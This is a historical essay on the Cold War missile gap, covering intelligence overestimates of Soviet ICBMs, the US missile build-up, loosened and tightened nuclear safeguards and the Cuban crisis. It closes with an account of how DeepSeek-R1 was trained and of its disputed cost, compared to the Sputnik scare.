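These forecasts must be compared carefully because the people who quote them mix missiles with launchers. In February 1960, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 175 to 270 missiles by mid-1961, but only 140 to 200 on launchers. A missile without a launcher can't be fired in a first salvo. The best figure for what the Soviets had is a count of launchers. Drawing on later analysis of the whole Soviet program, Parkinson and Potter give four in mid-1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, later made four well known as a count of missiles.

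The 500 in the December 1957 estimate refers to missiles, which the agencies imagined at 50 sites with five launchers each, or 250 launchers in all. The date is also less definite than people usually assume. Counting two to three years from a first capability between mid-1958 and mid-1959 gives a range of mid-1960 to mid-1962. Stoertz gave mid-1960 to mid-1961, apparently by adding only two years. Kaplan dates the 500 to the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 for a crash program, but he cites an earlier NIE, of 12 November 1957. The December estimate therefore allowed for 500 missiles by mid-1961, but not on its slowest schedule.

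| Date of estimate | Figure for about mid-1961 | Multiple of the actual 4 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles, on 250 launchers | About 63 (125 if missiles are set against launchers) |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers | 35 to 50 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 on launchers | 50 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 on launchers | About 38 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 on launchers | About 13 |
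| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers | About 13 to 25 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | About 3 to 6 |

The June 1961 row is the most surprising, because the agencies were by then estimating the current Soviet missile force and were still wrong by a factor of at least 12.

Forecasts for later years were less inaccurate. In February 1960 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 450 launchers in mid-1963, about four to five times the 91 they actually had. The Soviets did build a missile force, so the analysts had been wrong partly about its size and partly about its timing. The timing matters for judging the alarm because the feared danger was concentrated in 1961, when the agencies expected the Soviets to have their best opportunity, before the United States had many protected missiles of its own.

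The dissents are also easy to misreport. In February 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 185 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, which was within the agencies' common range. It disagreed with the other agencies about later years, predicting 640 for mid-1963, and about Soviet aims. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to dictate to the United States or destroy it as a world power. The other agencies thought the Soviets would settle for a force that could deter an attack, or strike first if they believed one was coming.

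The February estimate places the Army and Navy towards the low end of a range of 140 to 200 missiles for mid-1961, although Kaplan writes that it already had them predicting only 50. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their 50 beside the CIA's 150 and the Air Force's 200, all from the estimate of August 1960. The Army and Navy apparently cut their forecast sharply between the two estimates, while the search for launch sites was finding nothing. By June 1961 they expected only "a few" launchers.

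British intelligence also did better than the CIA on Soviet ICBMs, using very similar and perhaps identical raw intelligence but different assumptions. Its analysts were no better in general, since they did rather poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles for most of the period. The British ICBM estimates suggest that the evidence did not require the high American figures.

### From secret estimates to the 1960 campaign

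The first influential warning came from outside the agencies. In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee of private citizens, chaired by H. Rowan Gaither, to study fallout shelters. The committee widened its study to nuclear defense as a whole and presented the Gaither report on 7 November. The report warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground, and it called for large increases in spending. Eisenhower kept the report secret, but *The Washington Post* described its contents in December.

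Gaither's committee worried mostly about whether American forces would survive a surprise attack, and so did RAND's strategists. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, publicized this concern in January 1959 in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Wohlstetter insisted that the number of missiles on each side was not what mattered. But the vulnerability of the bombers still depended on how many missiles the Soviets could fire at them, and RAND saw a biased selection of the estimates. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending NIEs to contractors, so RAND's analysts saw mostly Air Force figures. According to Kaplan, they thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, but they did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

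Senator Symington, a former Air Force secretary, got his information from Thomas Lanphier. Lanphier had once been Symington's assistant and now worked for Convair, the company that built the Atlas ICBM. In the summer of 1958 he told Symington that the Soviets had tested many more ICBMs than the CIA was reporting. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles at the CIA. Dulles had the claim investigated, and the investigators found nothing to support it. They suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

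Lanphier's reasoning was good, however. Convair's engineers thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready, so a country that had run six could hardly deploy 100 missiles within a year or two. Either the Soviets had run many more tests or the official forecast was wrong. Lanphier chose the first explanation, which favored his employer. The CIA moved reluctantly towards the second over the following months. On 29 August Symington warned Eisenhower in a letter that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, but did not mention the U-2.

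The figures grew when journalists published them. In October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 for the United States. Four months later even the Air Force, the most pessimistic of the agencies, expected only 800 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. Eisenhower's critics in the Senate mostly heard the Air Force's numbers, and few people outside the intelligence agencies knew how much they disagreed with one another.

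Critics became suspicious when the official numbers fell. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Intentions were the better thing to estimate, but the change looked like a trick to make the gap disappear. Lyndon Johnson opened a joint Senate hearing on 29 January by saying he wanted to know why the yardstick had changed. Dulles answered that the CIA also had new evidence about Soviet decisions. The senators were skeptical, and Dulles left angry enough to order more study of the Soviet missile program.

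John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. McNamara later said that Symington had passed Kennedy the Air Force's figures. Eisenhower, irritated by the charge, arranged secret briefings for Kennedy and Johnson that summer, including one by Dulles in July. Kennedy kept repeating the charge, and some historians have concluded that he knew it was false.

The estimates make it unlikely that Kennedy could have learned from Dulles that there was no missile gap. In July 1960 no American agency knew that the Soviets had only four launchers. The official forecast was 140 to 200 for mid-1961, far above the 65 Atlas missiles that the United States had at one point scheduled for that year. If Dulles presented that forecast accurately, he described a Soviet lead. He could also have told Kennedy that nobody had found an operational launch site and that the agencies disagreed.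 Kennedy could therefore have learned that the gap was uncertain and smaller than Alsop's figures implied. He inflated the threat by campaigning with more certainty than the evidence allowed.

### Corona, Penkovskiy and the correction

The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960. The film showed no ICBM sites, but the next successful mission, in December, photographed one at Plesetsk. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile had exploded at Tyuratam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened, partly from the unusual number of aircraft flying to the range. They realized that the Soviets were developing a smaller replacement for the R-7, the first Soviet ICBM.

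McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had believed in the gap until they examined the satellite photographs themselves, without waiting for the agencies. In early February 1961 McNamara told reporters at a briefing that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favored the United States. The story embarrassed Kennedy, who said publicly that it was too early to judge. McNamara turned out to be right, but the satellites had covered little of the Soviet Union by then. Kent admitted in his note that month that the agencies did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had.

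Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, because they were putting enormous effort into building them. His account alone was not enough to overturn the estimates, but it made the analysts reconsider them. Parkinson and Potter report that when Inlow read the account, he recognized that there "really hadn't been much" evidence of production and deployment, despite three years of urgent searching.

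In June the agencies lowered their figure to between 50 and 100 launchers and formally acknowledged, for the first time, that they might have found so little because the Soviets had built few launchers. Photographs from June and July then showed two ICBM complexes and confirmed that many suspected areas had none. On 21 September 1961, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the agencies estimated 10 to 25 launchers and expected little increase in the coming months. They concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for the smaller one.

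The agencies reached this conclusion even though they believed they had good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had become better at recognizing launch sites, because sites in the field closely resembled installations they had already photographed at the test ranges. Their forecasts also became much more accurate once they had this evidence. For mid-1963 they predicted 75 to 125 launchers, and the Soviets had 91.

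The new estimate still showed a large Soviet missile force. The agencies counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. They had forecast almost the same number a year earlier and now had firmer evidence for it. America's European allies had faced this large force throughout the years of the supposed missile gap.

Four days after the agencies approved the September estimate, Alsop reported that the highest estimate of Soviet ICBMs had dropped from about 200 to well under 50. On 21 October, during the Berlin crisis, Gilpatric officially told business leaders in Virginia that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. Khrushchev could no longer expect to frighten American officials by claiming superiority.

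### Honest error or self-interest

In his 1968 review, Stoertz concluded that the estimates had contributed to the missile-gap crisis but had not caused it. He blamed the Soviet successes of 1957 and the way people outside the agencies had publicly compared forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans. Kaplan puts much more weight on institutional interests. The Air Force needed a large Soviet threat to justify its bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gained from a small one.

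Stoertz was an insider. He had been on the estimates staff and took notes when Symington and Lanphier confronted Dulles in August 1958, and he wrote his review for the director of the CIA to use with the incoming Nixon administration. Kaplan relied on interviews with participants, two decades after the events, for much of what he says about motives.

The dates support Stoertz's account of how the scare began. An Air Force panel warned on 30 September 1957, before Sputnik, that the Soviets might be able to attack with little risk by 1963, and Gaither's committee reported before the agencies produced their figure of 500. His case is weaker for 1959 and 1960. By then the first shock had passed, and Congress was arguing about numbers. McElroy and Dulles gave official forecasts in testimony, and even the lower ones seemed to confirm that a gap was coming. Without those forecasts, Symington would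 still have had his Air Force sources, but the administration could have contradicted him much more easily.

Kaplan's account fits the pattern of the dissents. The Air Force's estimates were high and the Army's and Navy's were low, as their budget interests would suggest. The CIA's own historians largely agree. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and thought they served the short-term interests of the services. Some SAC officers went further than the Air Force itself and claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barns and monasteries, which photographs of empty fields could not disprove.

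But budget interests explain the differences between the estimates better than the overestimate they shared, which also had other causes. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was four times the Army's and Navy's. The Army's and Navy's forecast was itself more than twelve times the real number, although both services would have gained from a lower one. The CIA had no bombers or missiles to buy, and its forecast was nearly 40 times the real number.

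Kaplan suggests that the error came from a belief about Soviet intentions. Even the CIA analysts who had exposed the bomber gap never doubted that the Soviets wanted a large force aimed at the United States as soon as possible. Anyone who started from that belief would read a successful test as the beginning of mass deployment, and photographs that showed no missiles as a sign that they were well hidden. The British started from different assumptions and reached a better estimate from much the same intelligence, which supports this explanation. On this reading, most of the error was honest, in the sense that the analysts believed their figures.

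Self-interest also discredited the people closest to the truth. Few analysts at the CIA or in the Air Force took the low Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because the figures looked like a move in a budget fight. Another excuse was the record of naval intelligence, whose head had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. The Army's argument about negative evidence was sound, but the Army had an obvious reason to make it.

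The best evidence for Kaplan's view comes from the end of the episode. In September 1961, the new photographs were available and the other agencies had changed their minds, but the Air Force dissented again. It held that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963.

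## American missiles and nuclear safeguards, 1957 to 1963

By September 1961, when most of the intelligence agencies stopped believing in the missile gap, the United States had been arming against it for almost four years. Yet five of its six main missiles were already in development before Sputnik. The Air Force had sped up work on Atlas, its first ICBM, in 1954 and ordered a second design, Titan, in 1955. Thor and Jupiter were intermediate-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union only from nearby countries. The Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Only Minuteman, a solid-fuel ICBM, was approved after Sputnik.

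### What Sputnik changed

In the year before Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration slowed its missile programs to save money. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program* (1964), a November 1956 plan dropped four Atlas squadrons. In August 1957, weeks before the launch, the National Security Council (NSC) curtailed contractors' overtime, lowered Titan's priority and limited Thor and Jupiter production to what the tests required. Part of the administration's response to Sputnik was to reverse much of this slowdown. According to an official U.S. Space Force history, the government "vastly increased" funding and reinstated earlier priorities.

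| Missile | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik | Entry into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Highest national priority from September 1955; four squadrons planned | Nine squadrons ordered in December 1957; 13 planned by January 1960 | First three on alert in October 1959 |
| Titan | Contract in October 1955; four squadrons planned | 11 squadrons planned in December 1958; 14 in January 1960 | First squadron in May 1962 |
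| Minuteman | Early studies | Development approved in February 1958; production in April 1960 | First squadron in February 1963 |
| Polaris | In development | Three submarines scheduled by December 1957; 14 approved by October 1960 | First patrol in autumn 1960 |
| Thor | Contract in December 1955; four squadrons promised to Britain in March 1957 | Deployment ordered in November 1957 | 60 in Britain by April 1960 |
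| Jupiter | In development | Deployment ordered in November 1957 | 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey by March 1962 |

Sputnik mainly affected the number of missiles. Just before the launch, the Air Force planned eight ICBM squadrons. By late December 1957 the government was funding 13, with about ten missiles each, and Eisenhower raised the total to 20 squadrons in December 1958 and 27 in January 1960. These figures come from an official history of 1957 to 1960 published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. When Eisenhower approved the 20 squadrons, the best estimates projected about 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1962, against 123 American ones. Fear of a missile gap is the obvious explanation for the increase.

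The alarm did less to speed up the first missiles. In December 1955 the Air Force planned to have 120 ICBMs at three bases by January 1960. By early 1957 it hoped only to have its first Atlases ready by then. *The Day of the Atlas* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) recounts that three nuclear-armed Atlases went on alert in California on 31 October 1959. The acceleration may have saved a few months against the 1957 schedule, but the Air Force still fell far short of its 1955 plan.

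The American ICBM program had top priority two years before Sputnik, and the Soviets tested an ICBM first. This timing weakens the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* that a mistaken American sprint hastened the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The argument works better as a criticism of how many missiles the United States went on to build.

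### The spending Eisenhower refused

In July 1957 Eisenhower set a ceiling of $38 billion a year on defense spending. After Sputnik he was willing to raise it, but not above $40 billion. The services asked for an extra $4 billion to $5 billion for fiscal 1959. Eisenhower's budget put total spending at just under $39.8 billion, less than 5% above the old ceiling.

The Gaither committee called for 600 Atlas and Titan missiles by mid-1963, when the programs then funded would provide 130. Its proposals, including fallout shelters, were estimated to cost $44 billion over five years. The Treasury and the president's economic advisers thought that estimate was much too low, and warned of sharp tax increases or large deficits.

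Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, doubted on technical grounds that the country should buy 600 first-generation missiles. Atlas was costly and cumbersome, and its liquid fuel made it hard to keep ready. Minuteman would be easier to keep on alert and to protect in an underground silo. Quarles was probably right, since the Air Force had retired every Atlas and Titan I by 1965.

Eisenhower kept refusing the larger requests. His administration declined to start producing Nike-Zeus, the Army's proposed defense against ICBMs, because decoys or a large enough attack could overwhelm it. The Air Force wanted 800 Minutemen by mid-1964, but in April 1960 Eisenhower set a goal of 150 by mid-1963. He believed Soviet missiles would not outweigh American bombers in the next few years. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him in early 1959 that the American strategic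 bomber force was four times as large as the Soviet one and "ten times as good".

Even so, the government spent freely. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programs that it started or accelerated right after Sputnik. In January 1958 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, complained that nobody had compared their merits. The Joint Chiefs' history nevertheless credits Eisenhower with countering the supposed gap without "massive expenditures", which is fair if his spending is compared with what his critics demanded.

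### Why the build-up reached 1,000 Minutemen

Kennedy's first defense plan, in early 1961, tripled the rate of building Polaris submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, already knew that the missile gap did not exist. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. A belief that the Soviets were ahead can hardly have been his reason for supporting the build-up. When the agencies cut their estimate that September, the administration kept its plan.

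McNamara defended the nuclear buildup in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. By then the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He argued that a planner must assume "a worst plausible case". In 1961 the Soviets had few ICBMs but enough industry to build many, and Washington could not be sure that they would not do so. He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal.

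Like the 1957 estimate of 500 Soviet missiles, this reasoning started from what Soviet factories could produce. McNamara was more candid, since he called his version a hedge and not a forecast. But hedging against a Soviet buildup can encourage one. In a passage quoted in University of Toronto Libraries' *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he said that a heavy American missile defense would give the Soviets a strong motive to add offensive missiles. A large force of Minutemen could give them a similar motive.

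The Soviet Union had built more than 1,000 ICBMs by the end of the 1960s. People can cite this as evidence either that the hedge was wise or that it provoked the Soviets. But Penkovskiy's warning of April 1961 suggests that a large Soviet effort was already under way, so part of the build-up would probably have happened anyway.

A hedge also does not explain why the United States stopped at 1,000. McNamara judged that being able to destroy 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation could deter an attack, according to two of his aides quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. In San Francisco he said that 400 one-megaton weapons would do more damage than that. The forces on alert alone carried over 2,200 weapons, mostly on missiles and bombers meant to survive a first strike. They could have lost four out of five of those weapons and still met his standard.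 The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* describes how his staff's calculations used high and low estimates of Soviet strength and subtracted the American forces that a surprise attack might destroy.

Much of the remaining explanation is political. In September 1960 the Navy proposed 400 Minutemen by mid-1965, the Army 800 and the Air Force 1,450. A force of 1,000 was more than the Army and Navy thought necessary but much less than the Air Force wanted. *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball's history of the Kennedy build-up (University of California Press), attributes the numbers largely to bargaining among the White House, McNamara, the services and Congress. Kennedy had also campaigned on the missile gap and promised more missiles, so cancelling them would have been awkward.

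Part of the build-up fixed a real weakness. In a 1963 report to NATO allies, reproduced by History in Pieces, McNamara said that nearly all American strategic forces had been at fixed, unprotected bases in 1961. Two years later, most were dispersed, protected or hidden at sea. A missile that can survive an attack does not have to be fired in a hurry, which makes an accidental war less likely. A few hundred Minutemen in silos would have brought much the same benefit.

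McNamara later held the number of Minuteman missiles at 1,000, but not the number of warheads. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for fiscal 1968 to 1972, he recommended fitting each of 400 Minutemen with several warheads aimed at separate targets.

### Safeguards that loosened

#### Deploying missiles before they were ready

Thor failed in its first three launch attempts and had its first fully successful flight on 20 September 1957. The Air Force received orders to deploy it on 27 November, three weeks before the first completely successful test of its guidance system. Flight testing continued until December 1959, by which time British crews already had three squadrons.

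Atlas was similar. The first missile of the D series, the combat version, failed in April 1959, and the first success came in July. The Air Force put three D-series missiles on alert that October. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5* attributes the rush to pressure from the apparent missile gap. It reports that in one four-month run of eight D-series tests, five flights were very successful and three met only some objectives. That success rate of about 63% is reasonable for a missile in development but poor for one on which deterrence depends.

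The practice of deploying missiles before they were fully tested predated Sputnik. In March 1954 an Air Force official proposed having four usable Atlas missiles by mid-1958, long before anyone could have finished testing them. Sputnik probably shortened the interval between testing and deployment, especially for Thor. The main danger was that the missiles would not work when needed, so they may have protected the country less than one would expect from their number.

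#### Warheads on allied soil

American law kept nuclear warheads in American custody, even at allied bases. Custody became harder to guarantee once allied crews operated missiles that had to be ready to fire within minutes. For the Thors in Britain, the two governments agreed on a dual-key system. A British officer controlled the launch, and an American officer had to turn a separate key to arm the warhead. Allied crews and American custodians also shared responsibility for the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey.

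The law on this point did not change, but physical control weakened. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 were alarmed to find a single American sentry guarding allied fighter planes loaded with nuclear bombs. Missiles had the same weakness as these aircraft, since custody could depend on one or two Americans at a foreign base.

Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed on the four Thor squadrons in March 1957, before Sputnik. In November, after the launch, the Joint Chiefs listed 13 more possible locations, but they later recommended stopping at eight squadrons because of the cost and the reluctance of some allies. According to the Joint Chiefs' official history, political and psychological motives probably mattered more than military ones. One such motive was to reassure frightened allies, so Sputnik very likely helped to put the Jupiters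 in Italy and Turkey.

#### The 1958 law on nuclear sharing

In July 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States share weapon designs, nuclear material and some weapon parts with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own nuclear weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The law still barred the government from giving away complete weapons.

The link to Sputnik is fairly strong. Macmillan came to Washington three weeks after the launch, and on 25 October 1957 Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for the change. But Eisenhower had long thought the old restrictions unfair to Britain. Sputnik gave him a good opportunity to ask for something he already wanted, as it did for supporters of federal aid to education.

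#### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

Eisenhower gave senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without asking him first. This policy predates Sputnik, although it looks like a response to the fear of a surprise missile attack. A 1956 policy paper, *NSC 5602/1*, already provided for authorization "given in advance", as the website The President and the Bomb shows. The same site reproduces *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft dated 6 February 1957. Eisenhower approved the guidelines that May.

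The detailed instructions came later, after Eisenhower had narrowed them. Burr (2001) published records of the process in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. At a meeting in June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving the power to a "local commander" would be "getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

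The rules depended on the type of attack. Commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting the president. If the Soviets attacked the United States or its forces abroad, a commander first had to make every effort to reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, a commander in Europe who could not reach him could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. A serious risk remained, Burr points out, because the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. A commander who was losing a conventional battle in Germany could therefore have started a nuclear war.

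Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement after the missile gap had disappeared. It was really based on the danger that an attack would kill the president or cut him off, which even a small Soviet missile force could do.

#### Bombers on alert

The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, had been working since the mid-1950s toward keeping a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. Its commander, General Thomas Power, began the alert at several bases on 1 October 1957, three days before Sputnik. SAC did not have the full third on alert until May 1960.

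Power's next proposal did depend on the supposed gap. In March 1959 he argued for keeping armed bombers in the air at all times, because he believed the Soviets might have 100 ICBMs by January 1960, a year earlier than the intelligence agencies forecast. The Joint Chiefs let him plan and train for this, with 12 B-52 flights a day, but postponed the airborne alert itself. The fiscal 1961 budget paid for only six flights a day. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs accepted Power's case for 29 a day.

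The mistaken belief in a missile gap contributed more to airborne alert than to any other loosening of safeguards, and the practice was dangerous. In January 1961 a B-52 on an airborne alert flight broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. The Strategic Air Command continued such flights until 1968.

### Limits that grew stronger

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, within 13 months of Sputnik's launch. This contradicts the State Department's account that talk of a test ban faded after Sputnik.

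Before Sputnik, the United States would accept a pause in nuclear testing only as part of a larger agreement that included inspections and an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. In September 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed separating the pause from the rest of the agreement, but the Joint Chiefs objected because they considered testing essential for developing reliable missile warheads. In January 1958 Eisenhower sided with the Chiefs, but he also approved his science advisers' proposal to study whether a test ban could be monitored.

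The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower had moved into the White House after Sputnik, changed the argument over a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing. In April the committee concluded that a ban would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and James Killian, the science adviser, took this finding to Eisenhower on 17 April. Eleven days later, without consulting the Joint Chiefs, Eisenhower proposed to Khrushchev that experts from both sides work out how to inspect a ban.

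The experts met in Geneva that summer and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts, which they thought had a good chance of detecting surface explosions as small as one kiloton. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. On 22 August Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviets also refrained and entered negotiations. Twining told him privately, "This is the worst mistake you've ever made, Mr. President."

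Sputnik contributed to this indirectly. Stassen and protesters around the world who objected to radioactive fallout had been pushing for a ban before the launch, and the Soviet announcement added diplomatic pressure. But Eisenhower needed technical advice that could withstand objections from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, and Sputnik had led him to bring the people who could give it into the White House. The alarm over Sputnik sped up missile development, but it also helped produce a restraint that the missile builders opposed.

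The Soviets tested twice more in early November 1958, after the pause in nuclear testing had begun, and the negotiators could not agree on inspections. The pause still lasted almost three years, through the period when Americans most feared a Soviet lead. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

The members of Congress who had found the lone sentry returned with a proposal for electronic locks that would keep a weapon from working without a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, but not for SAC's bombers and missiles at home. The order addressed a weakness that the spread of weapons to allied bases had made worse.

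### Soviet missiles in Cuba

The correction of the missile gap publicly exposed Khrushchev's weak position while the United States was building hundreds of ICBMs. But he had plenty of medium-range missiles that could reach much of the United States from Cuba, and in the spring of 1962 he decided to send some to the island.

The timing fits the idea that American strength and Soviet embarrassment pushed Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Roswell Gilpatric had publicly described American superiority in October 1961, and the Jupiters in Turkey became operational between November 1961 and March 1962. Khrushchev resented having American missiles so near his border, and missiles in Cuba would let Americans feel the same threat.

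Khrushchev also wanted the missiles in Cuba to defend the island. The United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and it continued to sponsor sabotage there. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave the defense of Cuba as his main purpose, though he added that the missiles would have helped to equalize the balance of power. Historians still disagree about whether Cuba or the nuclear balance mattered more to him, and some think he mainly wanted leverage over Berlin. Those who doubt the Cuban explanation point out that Soviet troops or a defense treaty might have protected the island with less risk. But Khrushchev may have believed that only nuclear weapons would deter a second invasion.

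The dates don't show which event led to Khrushchev's decision, since the invasion, the exposure of Soviet weakness and the Jupiters all came in the year or so before it. It seems likely that the missile balance made the plan to put missiles in Cuba attractive, and that the danger to Cuba made it possible, because Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had to agree. If so, the American build-up contributed to the crisis but was not enough to cause it.

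The Naval History and Heritage Command views the build-up very differently, crediting the superior American nuclear force with the peaceful end of the crisis. That force may well have made Khrushchev more cautious, but the United States also had overwhelming conventional strength around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiters from Turkey. American nuclear superiority had probably also helped to start the crisis.

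The United States removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963. That summer the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

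## DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: what was released and why it was compared to Sputnik

Outsiders could test R1 within days, so the main arguments were about how much it had cost and what it meant for the United States. DeepSeek also published a paper on how it had trained R1 and a report on the earlier model it had started from.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a model of that size much cheaper to train and run. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, notes that Google had used the design for machine translation in 2020, so V3's architecture was no "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

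In the next, more original stage, DeepSeek trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by trial and error alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them, mainly on whether the final result was correct. The training method then subtracted the average of the 16 scores from each score and divided by their standard deviation. If four answers were correct, each of those would get about +1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. The model would then become more likely to reason as it had in the correct answers. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training it also began to write longer answers and recheck its own steps.

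R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples before repeating the trial-and-error training. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with a round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The table compares the result with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, using scores from *DeepSeek-R1*.

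| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

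R1 and o1 were about level in mathematics and programming contests, while o1 was better at science and much better at recalling facts. Using o1 from mainland China was difficult, so DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, and the two sets of tests may have differed in their details. Ordinary users also liked R1. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

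DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. It also used R1's answers to train six smaller models, four based on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two on Llama models from the American company Meta. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and DeepSeek may have benefited from it too. In the revised version of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the model R1 was built on, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added such text on purpose. If V3 learned much from those answers, R1 is weaker evidence that a Chinese company could have got this far without learning from American models.

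### What the $5.6 million covered

People often gave the cost of R1 as $5.6 million. In *DeepSeek*, a podcast from Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Sinofsky and Casado (2025) listed an "alleged $5.6m cost" among the reasons R1 had attracted so much attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before the alarm began, had given that figure for the training of V3.

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The company trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so the figure estimates what the same work would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek warned alongside the figure that the estimate excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries. Huw Roberts noted in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary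 for the British defense think tank RUSI, that hardware, labor and experiments made the full cost significantly higher.

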